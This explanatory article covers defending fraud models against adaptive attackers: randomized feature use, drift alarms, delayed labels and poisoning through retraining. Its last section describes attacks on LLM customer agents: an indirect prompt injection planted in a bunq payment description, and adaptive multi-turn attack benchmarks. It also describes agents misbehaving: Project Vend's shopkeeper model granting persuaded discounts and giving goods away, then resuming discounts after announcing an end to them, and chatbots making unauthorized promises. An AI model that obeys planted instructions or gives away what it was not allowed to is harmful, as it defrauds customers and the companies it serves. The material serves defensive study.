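Fraud detectors can treat falsified features as pure gaming, because a thief who buys an old account does not become an honest customer. GAMER, a detector from several Chinese universities and the payments company Ant Group, ignores some features at random, so a fraudster may pay to falsify a feature and gain nothing. Tan, Zhao and colleagues presented GAMER in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* at a security conference in February 2026.

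One of its features is the time since an account passed verification. To falsify it, a fraudster must keep an account active for months or buy an old one. Tan and colleagues found that six-month-old accounts sold for about \$42 and new ones for about \$21.

Let $C_i$ be the cost of falsifying feature $i$, and $\Delta U_i$ the extra profit from doing so, before that cost, when the detector uses the feature. If the detector uses it with probability $p_i$, falsifying it changes the fraudster's expected profit by

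$$p_i\,\Delta U_i - C_i.$$

The fraudster is indifferent when this equals zero, at $p_i = C_i/\Delta U_i$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rule is

$$p_i = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{C_i}{\Delta U_i}\Big).$$

If an old account costs the fraudster \$21 more than a new one and would bring in an extra \$60, the detector should use account age 35% of the time. If the old account would bring in less than \$21 extra, the detector can always use account age. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the fraudster, because the detector makes a new random choice for each payment.

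Tan and colleagues illustrate this with one feature. The fraudster earns \$50 from each fraud that the detector misses and pays \$4 to falsify the feature. Without the feature, the detector misses 25% of frauds. With it, the detector misses 20.71% if the feature is genuine and 37.59% if it is false. The fraudster's expected profits are:

| | Fraudster falsifies the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
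|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | \$8.50 | \$12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | \$14.795 | \$10.355 |

The fraudster is indifferent when

$$8.5(1-p) + 14.795p = 12.5(1-p) + 10.355p,$$

which gives $p = 4/8.44 \approx 0.474$ and a profit of about \$11.48. The paper prints 0.4515 and \$11.342 instead, but those figures don't follow from its own payoffs. At 0.4515, falsifying the feature earns \$11.34 and leaving it alone earns \$11.53, so the fraudster would leave it alone.

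The fraudster's profit is \$14.80 if the detector always uses the feature. Never using the feature cuts that to \$12.50, and the random rule cuts it by only about another dollar. Fraud remains profitable because the rule removes only the extra profit from falsifying the feature.

### Two models and a test

Ignoring features wastes information when nobody has falsified them, so GAMER uses two models. The Completer trains normally and uses every feature. GAMER hides a new random set of features from the Selector at each training step, following the probabilities above, and also hides features when the Selector makes decisions.

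GAMER compares their scores for each payment:

$$\kappa = \big|\,\text{score}_{\text{Selector}} - \text{score}_{\text{Completer}}\,\big|.$$

A large gap suggests that someone has falsified a feature on which the Completer relies. Tan and colleagues set the limit from the training data, for example so that only 5% of genuine payments exceed it. The decision then follows three steps:

1. If the Completer flags the payment as fraud, GAMER flags it, since no fraudster would falsify features in order to get caught.
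2. If the Completer passes the payment and the gap is below the limit, GAMER passes it.
3. If the Completer passes the payment but the gap is above the limit, GAMER follows the Selector.

GAMER can therefore only add to the alarms that the Completer would raise alone. At a company that handles 110,000 payments a day, a 5% limit could send up to about 5,500 genuine payments a day to the Selector, which would wrongly flag some of them.

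### Simulated attacks

Tan and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high. They compared GAMER with four kinds of adversarial training on the IEEE-CIS payments. One used CW, an attack that searches for a small change that fools the model. The cost-aware attacker in the table had a limited budget and paid a different price to change each feature, while Square Attack ignored prices.

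| Neural network | No attack | Cost-aware attack, budget 20 | Cost-aware attack, budget 100 | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.419 | 0.045 |
| FGSM training | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.464 | 0.037 |
| PGD training | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.565 | 0.468 |
| TRADES | 0.592 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.480 |
| CW training | 0.609 | 0.595 | 0.542 | 0.414 |
| GAMER | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

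With no attack, adversarial training lowered the F1 score by 27% to 37%, while GAMER lowered it by 3.5%. GAMER also scored highest under every attack in the table. In a separate timing test, GAMER took about 10% longer than ordinary training, while PGD training took nearly eight times as long.

The comparison favours GAMER in some ways. In the cost-aware tests, it was given exactly what the attacker would pay to change each feature, while the adversarial training methods had no cost information. Those methods were also trained against changes of about a fifth of each feature's range, which may explain much of their loss on unattacked data. The experiments don't include adversarial training that takes costs into account, which would be a fairer comparison, or a model that drops the features that are cheapest to falsify.

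The researchers compared GAMER with a version that used each feature half the time, whatever its cost. Taking costs into account raised the F1 score by up to 16.4% on IEEE-CIS, but by at most 1.7% on the European card payments, where hiding features at random worked nearly as well.

### The attack of January 2023

The best evidence comes from real payments between businesses at a large, unnamed online payment company. Customers complained about 200 to 300 of its roughly 110,000 payments a day, and the researchers counted those complaints as fraud cases. They trained the models on payments from October and November 2022, each described by 302 features, and tested them on payments from the next two months.

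From 1 January 2023, attacks on the company rose sharply and doubled its loss rate for the month. The company's risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in its detection system and exploited them with falsified payments. The models' training data ended more than a month earlier, so the test shows how they performed on an attack that was not in that data.

GAMER raised the two-month F1 score from 0.550 to 0.683 with a neural network and from 0.534 to 0.666 with LightGBM, a type of boosted decision tree. Both gains are about 24%. Three of the four adversarial training methods did worse than no defence, and the best raised the neural network's score only to 0.583.

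The paper also reports a much larger gain of 67.5%, the average improvement over the Completer alone in a day-by-day comparison. It doesn't explain the calculation, but both figures could be right if 67.5% is the average of the daily percentage gains. Suppose the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.63 on one day and from 0.10 to 0.23 on another. The daily gains are 5% and 130%, which average 67.5%, but the average score rises only from 0.35 to 0.43, or 23%. The gain of about 24% is the better guide to overall performance.

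After deployment, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. This is what the theory predicts, but the paper doesn't describe a control group or explain how the company estimated the costs. Other changes could have contributed to the fall in attempts.

### What if the attacker tries again?

Random defences are older than GAMER. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of random forests, and reported better resistance to attack in tests on spam and network intrusion data.

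Randomness has a weakness, though, when attackers can easily retry. A fixed defence gives the same answer every time, so repeating a failed attack achieves nothing. But if a defence makes a fresh random choice each time and has a 90% chance of stopping a particular attack, it stops ten attempts in a row with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

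They also tested whether well-known random defences for images need their randomness. One defence, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating among just three fixed patterns matched the fully random version.

Retrying a payment is rarely cheap for fraudsters, because they can lose the card or account when a payment is refused. If each attempt uses up a \$21 account and 10% of attempts succeed, each success costs the fraudster \$210 on average. A random rule also helps against a gang that has found a reliable trick, because some of the gang's repeat attempts will fail. Under a fixed rule, the gang can repeat the trick until the company notices.

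An attacker can also look for one change that works whichever features the detector uses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a change that works against a moderate number of random choices often works against the rest. It recommends testing random defences with attacks built this way. Tan and colleagues don't report such tests, so GAMER's scores against Square Attack and similar methods may be too high.

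### When the prices are wrong

GAMER's probabilities are only as accurate as its estimates of cost and profit. For the real payments, security experts at the company sorted the features into three groups and agreed on typical costs of \$81, \$72.25 and \$42.25, against a profit of \$100. Dividing cost by profit gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42. The paper instead uses 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65, the square roots of those numbers.

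The square root probably comes from the simulations, where the researchers estimated the profit from each feature as $\Delta U_i = \sqrt{B\,C_i}$, with $B$ the attacker's budget. But if falsifying a feature in the cheapest group really earned \$100, using it 65% of the time would give the fraudster an expected \$65 for an outlay of \$42.25, so falsifying it would still be profitable.

Modest errors in the costs may not matter much. When Tan and colleagues altered the costs at random by up to 300%, the average F1 score fell by only 6.5%, though real errors may follow a pattern.

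A defence that treats features as independent may leave attacks profitable. Buying an old account can give a fraudster a misleading account age, payment history and set of past contacts all at once. Suppose falsifying each feature earns the fraudster \$60 when the defender uses it, and the defender assumes that each costs \$42 to falsify. Under the formula, the defender uses each feature 70% of the time. If a single \$42 purchase falsifies all three and the gains add up, the fraudster expects to earn 3 × 0.7 × \$60 = \$126, a profit of \$84.

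Attackers' costs can also fall. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) describes a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Similar tools could keep accounts active for months with little human work. In Tan and colleagues' one-feature game, cutting the cost of falsification from \$4 to \$1 lowers the best probability from 0.47 to 0.12 and raises the fraudster's profit from \$11.48 to \$12.25. The feature is then hardly worth using, because the fraudster's profit would be \$12.50 if it were ignored.

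### Where the attackers go

A defence that makes fraud less profitable on one platform may push it onto another. Tan and colleagues report that, according to regulators' data, attackers moved to other payment platforms after GAMER raised their costs. The company benefits, but total fraud falls by less than the drop the company measures on its own platform.

The market for fake accounts reacts in a similar way. The Cambridge researchers track the price of getting a fake account past a platform's text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the price averaged \$4.93 in Japan and \$3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but only \$0.26 in the United States and \$0.10 in Britain. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian registrations but kept selling those from other countries.

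Defenders may do better to target a step that fraudsters can't easily replace. He and Loh (2026), who work at the Asian ride-hailing and payments company Grab, argue in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* that this step is getting the money out. Scripts can create thousands of customer accounts cheaply, but each merchant account or bank card that receives the money needs its own identity check. Large gangs therefore tend to send many payments to a few recipients.

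Their method looks for recipients with too many suspicious customers. Suppose 5% of all customers use a modified phone, which is weak evidence of fraud because many honest people do so too. In a simplified version of the test, a merchant with $n$ customers, of whom $k$ use modified phones, gets the score

$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the overall share. A merchant with 1,000 customers should have about 50 with modified phones. If it has 200, then $z$ is about 22, far too high to be chance.

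He and Loh tested the method on data from two past attacks. In one, which abused promotional offers, only 16% of the customers with the warning sign were fraudsters. Restricting alarms to customers with the sign who also paid suspicious recipients raised the share of fraudsters to over 91% and still caught more than 99% of known fraudsters. In the other, a credit card fraud, only 55.9% of known fraudsters showed the warning sign, so the method missed the rest.

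Grab could publish this rule without making it much easier to beat, because a gang would have to pay for more recipients to avoid it. The rule is also easier to explain than GAMER's. GAMER may refuse a payment that it would have approved if it had happened to hide different features, which is a problem where a company must give reasons for its decisions.

The advantage of targeting recipients depends on recipients staying expensive for fraudsters. He and Loh expect the method to work less well where fraudsters can cash out through loosely regulated cryptocurrency services or resell digital goods automatically, because both make it cheaper to spread the money across recipients.

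## Can monitoring catch a new attack before the losses mount?

Fraudsters who find a way around a defence will keep using it until the bank notices and reacts. The loss is roughly

$$\text{loss} = \text{frauds per day} \times \text{average amount} \times \text{days until the bank stops them}.$$

At 500 frauds a day and \$200 each, the bank loses \$100,000 a day. That comes to \$4.5 million if stopping the attack takes 45 days and \$0.5 million if it takes 5. If the gang expands a trick that works, so that the number of frauds grows by 5% a day, the losses rise to about \$16 million over 45 days and about \$0.55 million over 5.

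### What a bank can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A change in who applies or what they send | Minutes to days | Holidays, a new product |
| Scores | More payments landing just below the threshold | Minutes to days | A faulty feature |
| Patterns of queries | Someone testing the system | Minutes to weeks | Customers retrying a failed payment |
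| Disagreement between models | Payments that fool one model but not another | As soon as both models score the payment | Unusual but honest purchases |
| Confirmed outcomes | Actual fraud | Hours to months | Customers disputing payments they made |

Confirmed fraud is the most reliable signal, but it usually arrives last. Other signals can arrive much sooner, but somebody has to rule out innocent causes. GAMER, the fraud detector that compares two models, measures how much they disagree on each payment. A sudden rise in the number of large disagreements could warn the company before any customer complains, unless the new attack fools both models.

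### Why the standard drift alarm misses rare fraud

A lender that grants 100 loans with an average default risk of 5% may have to wait a year to see whether about five borrowers default. In the meantime, it can check whether its customers still resemble the people on whose records it built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. The lender sorts customers into $k$ bands, for example by score. If $q_j$ is the share in band $j$ when the lender built the model and $p_j$ is the share now, the index is

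$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

It is zero if nothing has changed. Lenders customarily start to worry at about 0.1 and treat 0.2 or 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose that 10% of a bank's payments normally fall in one band of low scores. A new attack puts 500 frauds a day into that band, raising its share of 1,000,000 payments from 10% to 10.05%. With two bands, this one and everything else, the index is

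$$0.0005\ln\frac{0.1005}{0.1} - 0.0005\ln\frac{0.8995}{0.9} \approx 0.000003.$$

The index would not reach 0.1 until about 113,000 extra payments a day fell in the band.

A more sensitive test would not help much. Even if customers' habits stayed the same, the daily count in the band would vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 300$. The 500 frauds amount to less than two standard deviations, and a payday or a holiday can easily change the count by more than that.

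The index also can't identify the cause of a shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, the whole population looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. They also warn against watching only the average predicted risk, because changes that raise it can offset changes that lower it.

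### Smaller groups and linked accounts

The same 500 frauds stand out more in a smaller group. Suppose they all go to online gift-card shops that normally receive 2,000 payments a day, 200 of them in the low-score band. The band then holds 700 of 2,500 payments, or 28%, and the two-band index for these shops is 0.23.

Groups can also be too small. At a shop with 20 payments a day, the index would pass 0.1 by chance on about one day in six, counting the days when the band is empty and the formula fails. A bank monitoring 10,000 such shops separately would get more than 1,600 false alarms a day.

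Attackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by spreading their payments over many shops, but those payments may still share a phone, a delivery address or an account that receives the money. If 500 fraudulent payments a day go to 500 shops but come from 10 phones, each phone averages 50 payments a day, which few honest customers make. A test by He and Loh uses such links to find recipients with too many suspicious customers.

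### Attacks during economic stress

A downturn makes drift alarms harder to interpret, because honest customers' incomes, debts and spending change too. It may also make models easier to fool, according to *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025).

Baviskar split Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices. Periods with a VIX below 15 counted as calm and those above 20 as stressed. Baviskar trained a separate boosted-tree model for each type of period and attacked both models by moving each feature by up to 0.1. The area under the ROC curve fell from 1.000 to 0.955 for the calm-period model and to 0.912 for the stressed-period model, almost twice the drop.

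Two other measures in the same paper, however, worsened more in calm periods than in stressed ones. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points compared with 38, and the forecast loss rose by 213% compared with 198%.

The perfect score before the attack is also suspicious. Niewzwaag and colleagues' transformer reached 0.905 on Lending Club loans, so a score of 1.000 suggests that Baviskar's data included information recorded after borrowers had defaulted. Baviskar's figures for missed defaults can't be right as described either. Flagging the riskiest 10% of calm-period loans reportedly missed only 2.9% of defaults, but 17.4% of all calm-period loans defaulted, so flagging 10% must miss at least 42% of the defaults.

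Stress could plausibly help attackers if, as Baviskar suggests, it pushes more borrowers' scores close to the threshold, where small changes matter most. This study is weak evidence that it does, because the United States was not in recession in 2014 or 2015 and the two models were trained on different numbers of loans.

### Spotting the search itself

An attacker who experiments on the live system leaves traces before the main attack. In card testing, criminals make thousands of small charges to find out which stolen cards still work, but those charges are hard to spot among a large shop's ordinary sales. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* describes how the payments company Stripe replaced separate models with a single one trained on tens of billions of payments. Stripe first tried the new model on card testing at large merchants.

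A more general method looks for requests that are too similar. The system stores recent requests and raises an alarm if a new request $x$ has more than $m$ close neighbours among them:

$$\#\{\,i : d(x, x_i) < r\,\} > m,$$

where $d$ measures how different two requests are and $r$ is the distance that counts as close. For example, a lender might receive 13 applications in a day with the same loan amount, purpose and employer, but with stated incomes that rise in steps of \$1,000 from \$40,000 to \$52,000. Each application looks normal, but together they suggest that someone is searching for the approval threshold.

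Honest borrowers also try several amounts before they apply, so a wide radius or a low limit will catch them too. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts and weeks, or make them look less alike by changing fields that barely affect the decision. Monitoring also cannot detect any practice the attacker does on a stand-in model.

Even so, forcing attackers to spread their queries across many accounts raises their costs. The winning team in the phishing contest needed 320 queries. If a company blocked each account after five similar queries, the same search would take 64 accounts, or about \$1,340 at \$21 each.

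### Labels that arrive late

Investigators can quickly label the few cards they check. Most other labels arrive late, because the system counts a payment as legitimate only after a set time, such as a month, passes without a dispute.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) reproduced this arrangement in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* with more than 75 million online card payments. In their main tests, investigators checked 100 cards a day, and the labels for all other payments arrived a week late. An idealised model that immediately received every label detected fraud better than one trained only on the late labels.

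The investigators' labels are fresh, but they are biased because they cover only cards the model had already flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the late ones, then averaged their fraud probabilities. This produced more accurate alarms than training one model on all the labels together, where the late labels far outnumbered the fresh ones.

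The researchers also joined data from months far apart to imitate a sudden change in behaviour. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the averaged models and by 12.5% with the model trained only on late labels.

A card's later payments can provide evidence of fraud before anyone complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* reports that about 70% of defrauded cards had made at least three more payments within a day of the first fraud. Investigators had blocked only 30% of the cards by then, so at least 40% were still open and had at least three later payments to examine.

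The researchers trained a neural network to classify each payment using the payments before and after it, and it did better than a similar network that used only the earlier ones. If a card's first purchase abroad is followed by several more in the same area, the customer is probably travelling, whereas a burst of further suspicious payments suggests theft.

### Labels that never arrive

Waiting doesn't help with refused customers, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem when people also change their behaviour in response to the model. The lender's decisions then alter the population, and the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts.

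One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the cases the model would refuse. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat explained that this sampling lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data for the next one.

Suppose the bank that flags 11,780 payments a day, 1,800 of them fraudulent, refuses them all. If it instead approved a random 1% of them, it would let through about 118 payments, including 18 frauds. At \$200 each, the frauds would cost \$3,600 a day. The other 100 payments would turn out to be honest, and because each represents 100 similar payments, the bank could estimate that it normally refuses about 10,000 honest payments a day.

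The bank can lower the cost by approving the riskiest payments less often. If it approves payment $i$ with probability $w_i$, it counts that payment as $1/w_i$ payments in the estimate. Fraudsters gain little from these occasional approvals, because a 1% chance of stealing \$200 is worth \$2, much less than the \$42 price of an old account.

Another option is to estimate the missing labels. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which uses a language model to propose changes to payment rules, tested this on past payments whose true labels were available. The system caught 12.3 percentage points more fraud than a model that never changed when it used estimated labels for blocked payments, and 15.0 points more when it used the true labels. The estimates were good enough to choose a rule, but according to the paper, they do not show whether any particular blocked payment was legitimate.

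Approving some payments that the model would refuse exposes false positives, but it does not find the frauds that the model lets through. To find those, someone has to investigate cases that look less suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk. If three claims have predicted risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the insurer can check only one, their chances of being chosen would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

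Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that card investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably honest, because each such check leaves a riskier payment unexamined. Purely random checks would also find very little. With 500 new frauds among 1,000,000 payments, five random checks a day would find one about every 400 days. Extra checks are more useful where another signal has already changed, such as at the gift-card shops.

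### From alarm to repair

Stripe's guide to fraud management divides the response into detection, investigation, confirmation, and refinement and mitigation. It also lists the time it takes to develop new rules among the things to measure. Few companies publish these times, so outsiders can rarely tell whether 5 days or 45 is closer to normal.

A hand-written rule is usually the quickest fix because it needs only a few confirmed examples. The bank might require a one-time code for gift-card purchases above \$150 from an unfamiliar phone. Suppose it introduces this rule on day 5, the rule stops 400 of the 500 daily frauds, and a retrained model stops the rest on day 15. The attack then costs \$700,000 instead of the \$1.5 million it would have cost without the rule. The rule should have an end date because it also inconveniences honest customers, and fraudsters will soon keep their purchases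 below the \$150 threshold.

Before the retrained model takes over, the bank can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live payments while the old model still makes the decisions. This shows how many alarms the new model would raise and whether it is fast enough. It can't show how fraudsters will respond, because the new model's decisions don't affect them yet. It also doesn't produce outcomes for payments that the old model refuses. The bank should also test the new model on stored examples of earlier attacks, since training against the latest one can reopen old weaknesses.

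If the new model performs badly after release, the bank can roll back to the old one, provided it has kept the old thresholds and feature calculations as well as the model. The bank should keep the temporary rule in place until it has confirmed that the new model works, because the attack already gets past the old model.

### When missed fraud becomes training data

Retraining can make an attack worse. If nobody disputes a fraud in time, the system labels it honest and trains on it. The evasion attack then becomes a poisoning attack, even though the attacker never directly altered the training data.

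A bank might flag any transfer of more than twice a customer's average. If a customer has made five transfers of €200, the limit is €400. A thief then sends €390, which passes, and the bank adds it to the customer's history. The average rises to about €232 and the limit to about €463. Further thefts of €460 and €520 also pass, raising the limit to about €593.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) tested a more elaborate version on real transfers from an Italian bank, with artificial frauds added. The simulated attacker could see 30 victims' past transfers and send money from their accounts, as criminals can with malware. The attacker checked each planned theft on a stand-in for the bank's fraud detector and reduced the amount if the stand-in flagged it. On average, the stand-in rejected about nine in ten planned thefts, so these never reached the bank.

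Thefts that the bank's model missed entered its training data as legitimate payments, and the attacker then tried larger amounts. Once the bank caught a theft, it protected that victim for the rest of the test. With little or no knowledge of the bank's system, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342 over eight weeks, depending on the bank's model and the attacker's strategy. The bank eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims.

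Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most cases. More frequent retraining brings in both new information and mislabelled fraud sooner.

The successful thefts made up only about one or two in every 10,000 payments. Lunghi and colleagues doubted that a gang could inject enough payments to matter, but this attacker needed to affect decisions about only a few victims. Lunghi and colleagues also note that researchers developed most attacks against static systems, whereas banks process a continuous stream of payments.

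Retraining may not explain all of the growth in the thefts. A successful theft also raises the victim's recent average, which makes the next large transfer less unusual by comparison, even if the model is never retrained. Testing the same attack against a fixed model would separate the two effects.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a thesis from the same university, builds on Monti's work, using a better stand-in model and 15 victims. When the attacker had partial knowledge of the system, detection rates ranged from 0% to 50%, while in Monti's version of the experiment they were always above 58%.

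Removing unusual payments from the training data did not reliably help in Paladini and colleagues' tests, because the attacker had designed the thefts to look ordinary. When the attacker knew nothing about the system, the effect of two versions of this defence on the average amount stolen ranged from a 19% fall to a 46% rise.

The researchers' own defence worked better. They altered real payments to resemble a careful thief's, labelled them as fraud and added them to the training data. This cut the average theft from about €187,000 to €1,330 when the bank used XGBoost, and from about €267,000 to €114,000 when it used a neural network. The defence worked mainly by catching the first theft. Once a theft got through, the model struggled to detect the larger ones that followed. The defence also assumes that the original training data is clean and that the bank knows roughly how the attacker operates.

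False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and these detectors had already flagged between 4% and 9% of honest payments.

A bank can also repair some of the damage afterwards. When investigators confirm a fraud, they typically check the card's other recent payments, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe. The bank can then relabel any earlier thefts as fraud and retrain its model. In the meantime, it can go back to a model from before the first theft, if it kept one.

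## What changes when a language model talks to the customer and decides?

In the pipelines described so far, a model returned a score and ordinary software decided what to do with it. Shops and banks now also use agents, which are language models that talk to customers and can take actions such as issuing a refund or a discount code. A fraud model that goes wrong gives a bad score, but an agent that goes wrong may pay out money, reveal someone's details or promise something the company never offered.

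### Why text is harder to check than a payment

A bank can reject a payment record that breaks the rules, but no such rules apply to a complaint about a broken kettle, which can be any length and in any language. Nobody can list all the feasible messages and train the model against the worst of them.

A fraud model also keeps its instructions separate from its data. Training fixes how it treats an amount, and nothing a thief types into the amount field can change that. But an agent receives the operator's rules, the customer's messages and any records it looks up as one long text. Developers train language models to give the operator's rules priority, but the models learn this from examples and sometimes fail to do it.

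The simplest way to exploit an agent is to lie to it, for example by claiming that a delivered parcel never arrived. This kind of persuasion works on human staff too. In direct prompt injection, the customer writes text meant to override the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants the text in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a product review or a payment description, and the customer talking to the agent may be the victim.

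These attacks need different defences. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch a false story about a parcel, but checking the courier's delivery record might. Checking the customer's identity does not stop instructions that a stranger has planted in that customer's records.

### What has gone wrong in practice

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an indirect injection that their security company, Blue41, found at bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent payments, it read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. Such a message is convincing because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real payments.

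The bank already had filters, but the description looked like ordinary payment data when checked on its own. The bank had no check on what a stranger's text could make the assistant show. Blue41 suggested giving the assistant fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its replies and monitoring it for unusual output. Blue41 says that it and bunq confirmed that the bank's changes fixed the problem. The controlled test showed that the attack was possible, but not that criminals had used it.

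Filtering can also be weaker on one route to the model than on another. In July 2026, Rein Security reported a chain of five weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). The search field screened the purpose of requests less strictly than the chat did, which made it easier to attack. The retailer needed the same check on every route to the model.

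In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Employees needed only persuasion to get numerous discount codes from the model, and it let many other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned the discounts, the model announced a plan to end them, but it went back to offering them within days. The model could change prices in the checkout system, and no separate check stopped it from selling at a loss.

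For the second phase, the company used newer models and added a supervising model as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, much like fraud detectors trained on the same data.

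Requiring the shopkeeper to follow procedures worked better. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its offers more realistic. It also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The shop became more successful, but *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested a version in their newsroom still found ways to get free goods.

An agent can cause trouble just by promising something, even if it issues nothing. Fast Company reports that in late 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet for one dollar. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a homeowner in Utah, an honest customer, who simply asked a home-warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot agreed, but according to Moneywise, the money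 did not come. In both cases, the chatbot made an offer that nothing had checked against what the company was willing to pay or accept.

Companies may be liable for such promises. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after a customer relied on wrong information from its chatbot, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Users turned Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, into a free general-purpose chatbot, and Amazon paid for the computing. Some popular stories about similar misuse are false. In 2026, viral posts claimed that the customer-service bots of McDonald's and Chipotle would write computer code for free. Chipotle said the viral image was doctored and its bot could not write code. A McDonald's investigation found no evidence for the claim, according to a source quoted by Fast Company.

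### What happens when an attacker can try again

A customer who fails to persuade an agent can open a new chat and use what the first one revealed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much this helps. They wrote 21 scenarios, each with a job for the defending model, text the attacker controls and a test of whether the attack worked. In one, the model sorts support tickets and must keep a referral code out of its replies. In another, it reviews suppliers, and the attacker wins if a particular supplier scores at least 70.

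Another language model played the attacker. It had up to 15 attempts and could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time. The researchers paired three attacking models with three defending models and ran each pair five times on every scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows how often the attacker won:

| Defending model | First attempt | Within 15 attempts |
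|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A company that tested each attack once would have concluded that these models were almost perfectly safe. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

These figures alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{15}$), which is close to the measured rate. So Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no such history won none.

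Memory also helped the defender. In another test on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defender had no record of earlier attempts and 31.5% when it had one. A shop could show its agent a customer's earlier chats, although an attacker with several accounts could still appear to be a new customer each time.

A model that resists attacks well on average can still have a serious weakness. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. When attackers invented an authority to change a decision, they succeeded 26 times out of 60 against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude. A company should therefore test a model on the job it will do, because the model with the best average may be the worst at that job.

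Better instructions fixed only some of these weaknesses. The researchers added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. It fell to zero in the two scenarios about invented authority, but the secret leaked just as often as before.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When the researchers replayed 62 successful attack sequences, the sequences worked again on the same model 67.2% of the time and on other models 11.8% of the time. A customer who finds a working approach can therefore share it with others, but it will often fail at a company that uses a different model.

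The benchmark probably exaggerates the difference between one attempt and fifteen, because its designers revised the scenarios to let attacks emerge over several rounds. The three defending models could not use tools in these tests, so no money moved, and newer models have since replaced them. The exact percentages matter less than the finding that an attacker who learns from failure can do far more than a single attempt would show.

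### Training models to resist

Developers train language models on attacks much as banks train fraud models on altered payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The training is meant to make the model resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones.

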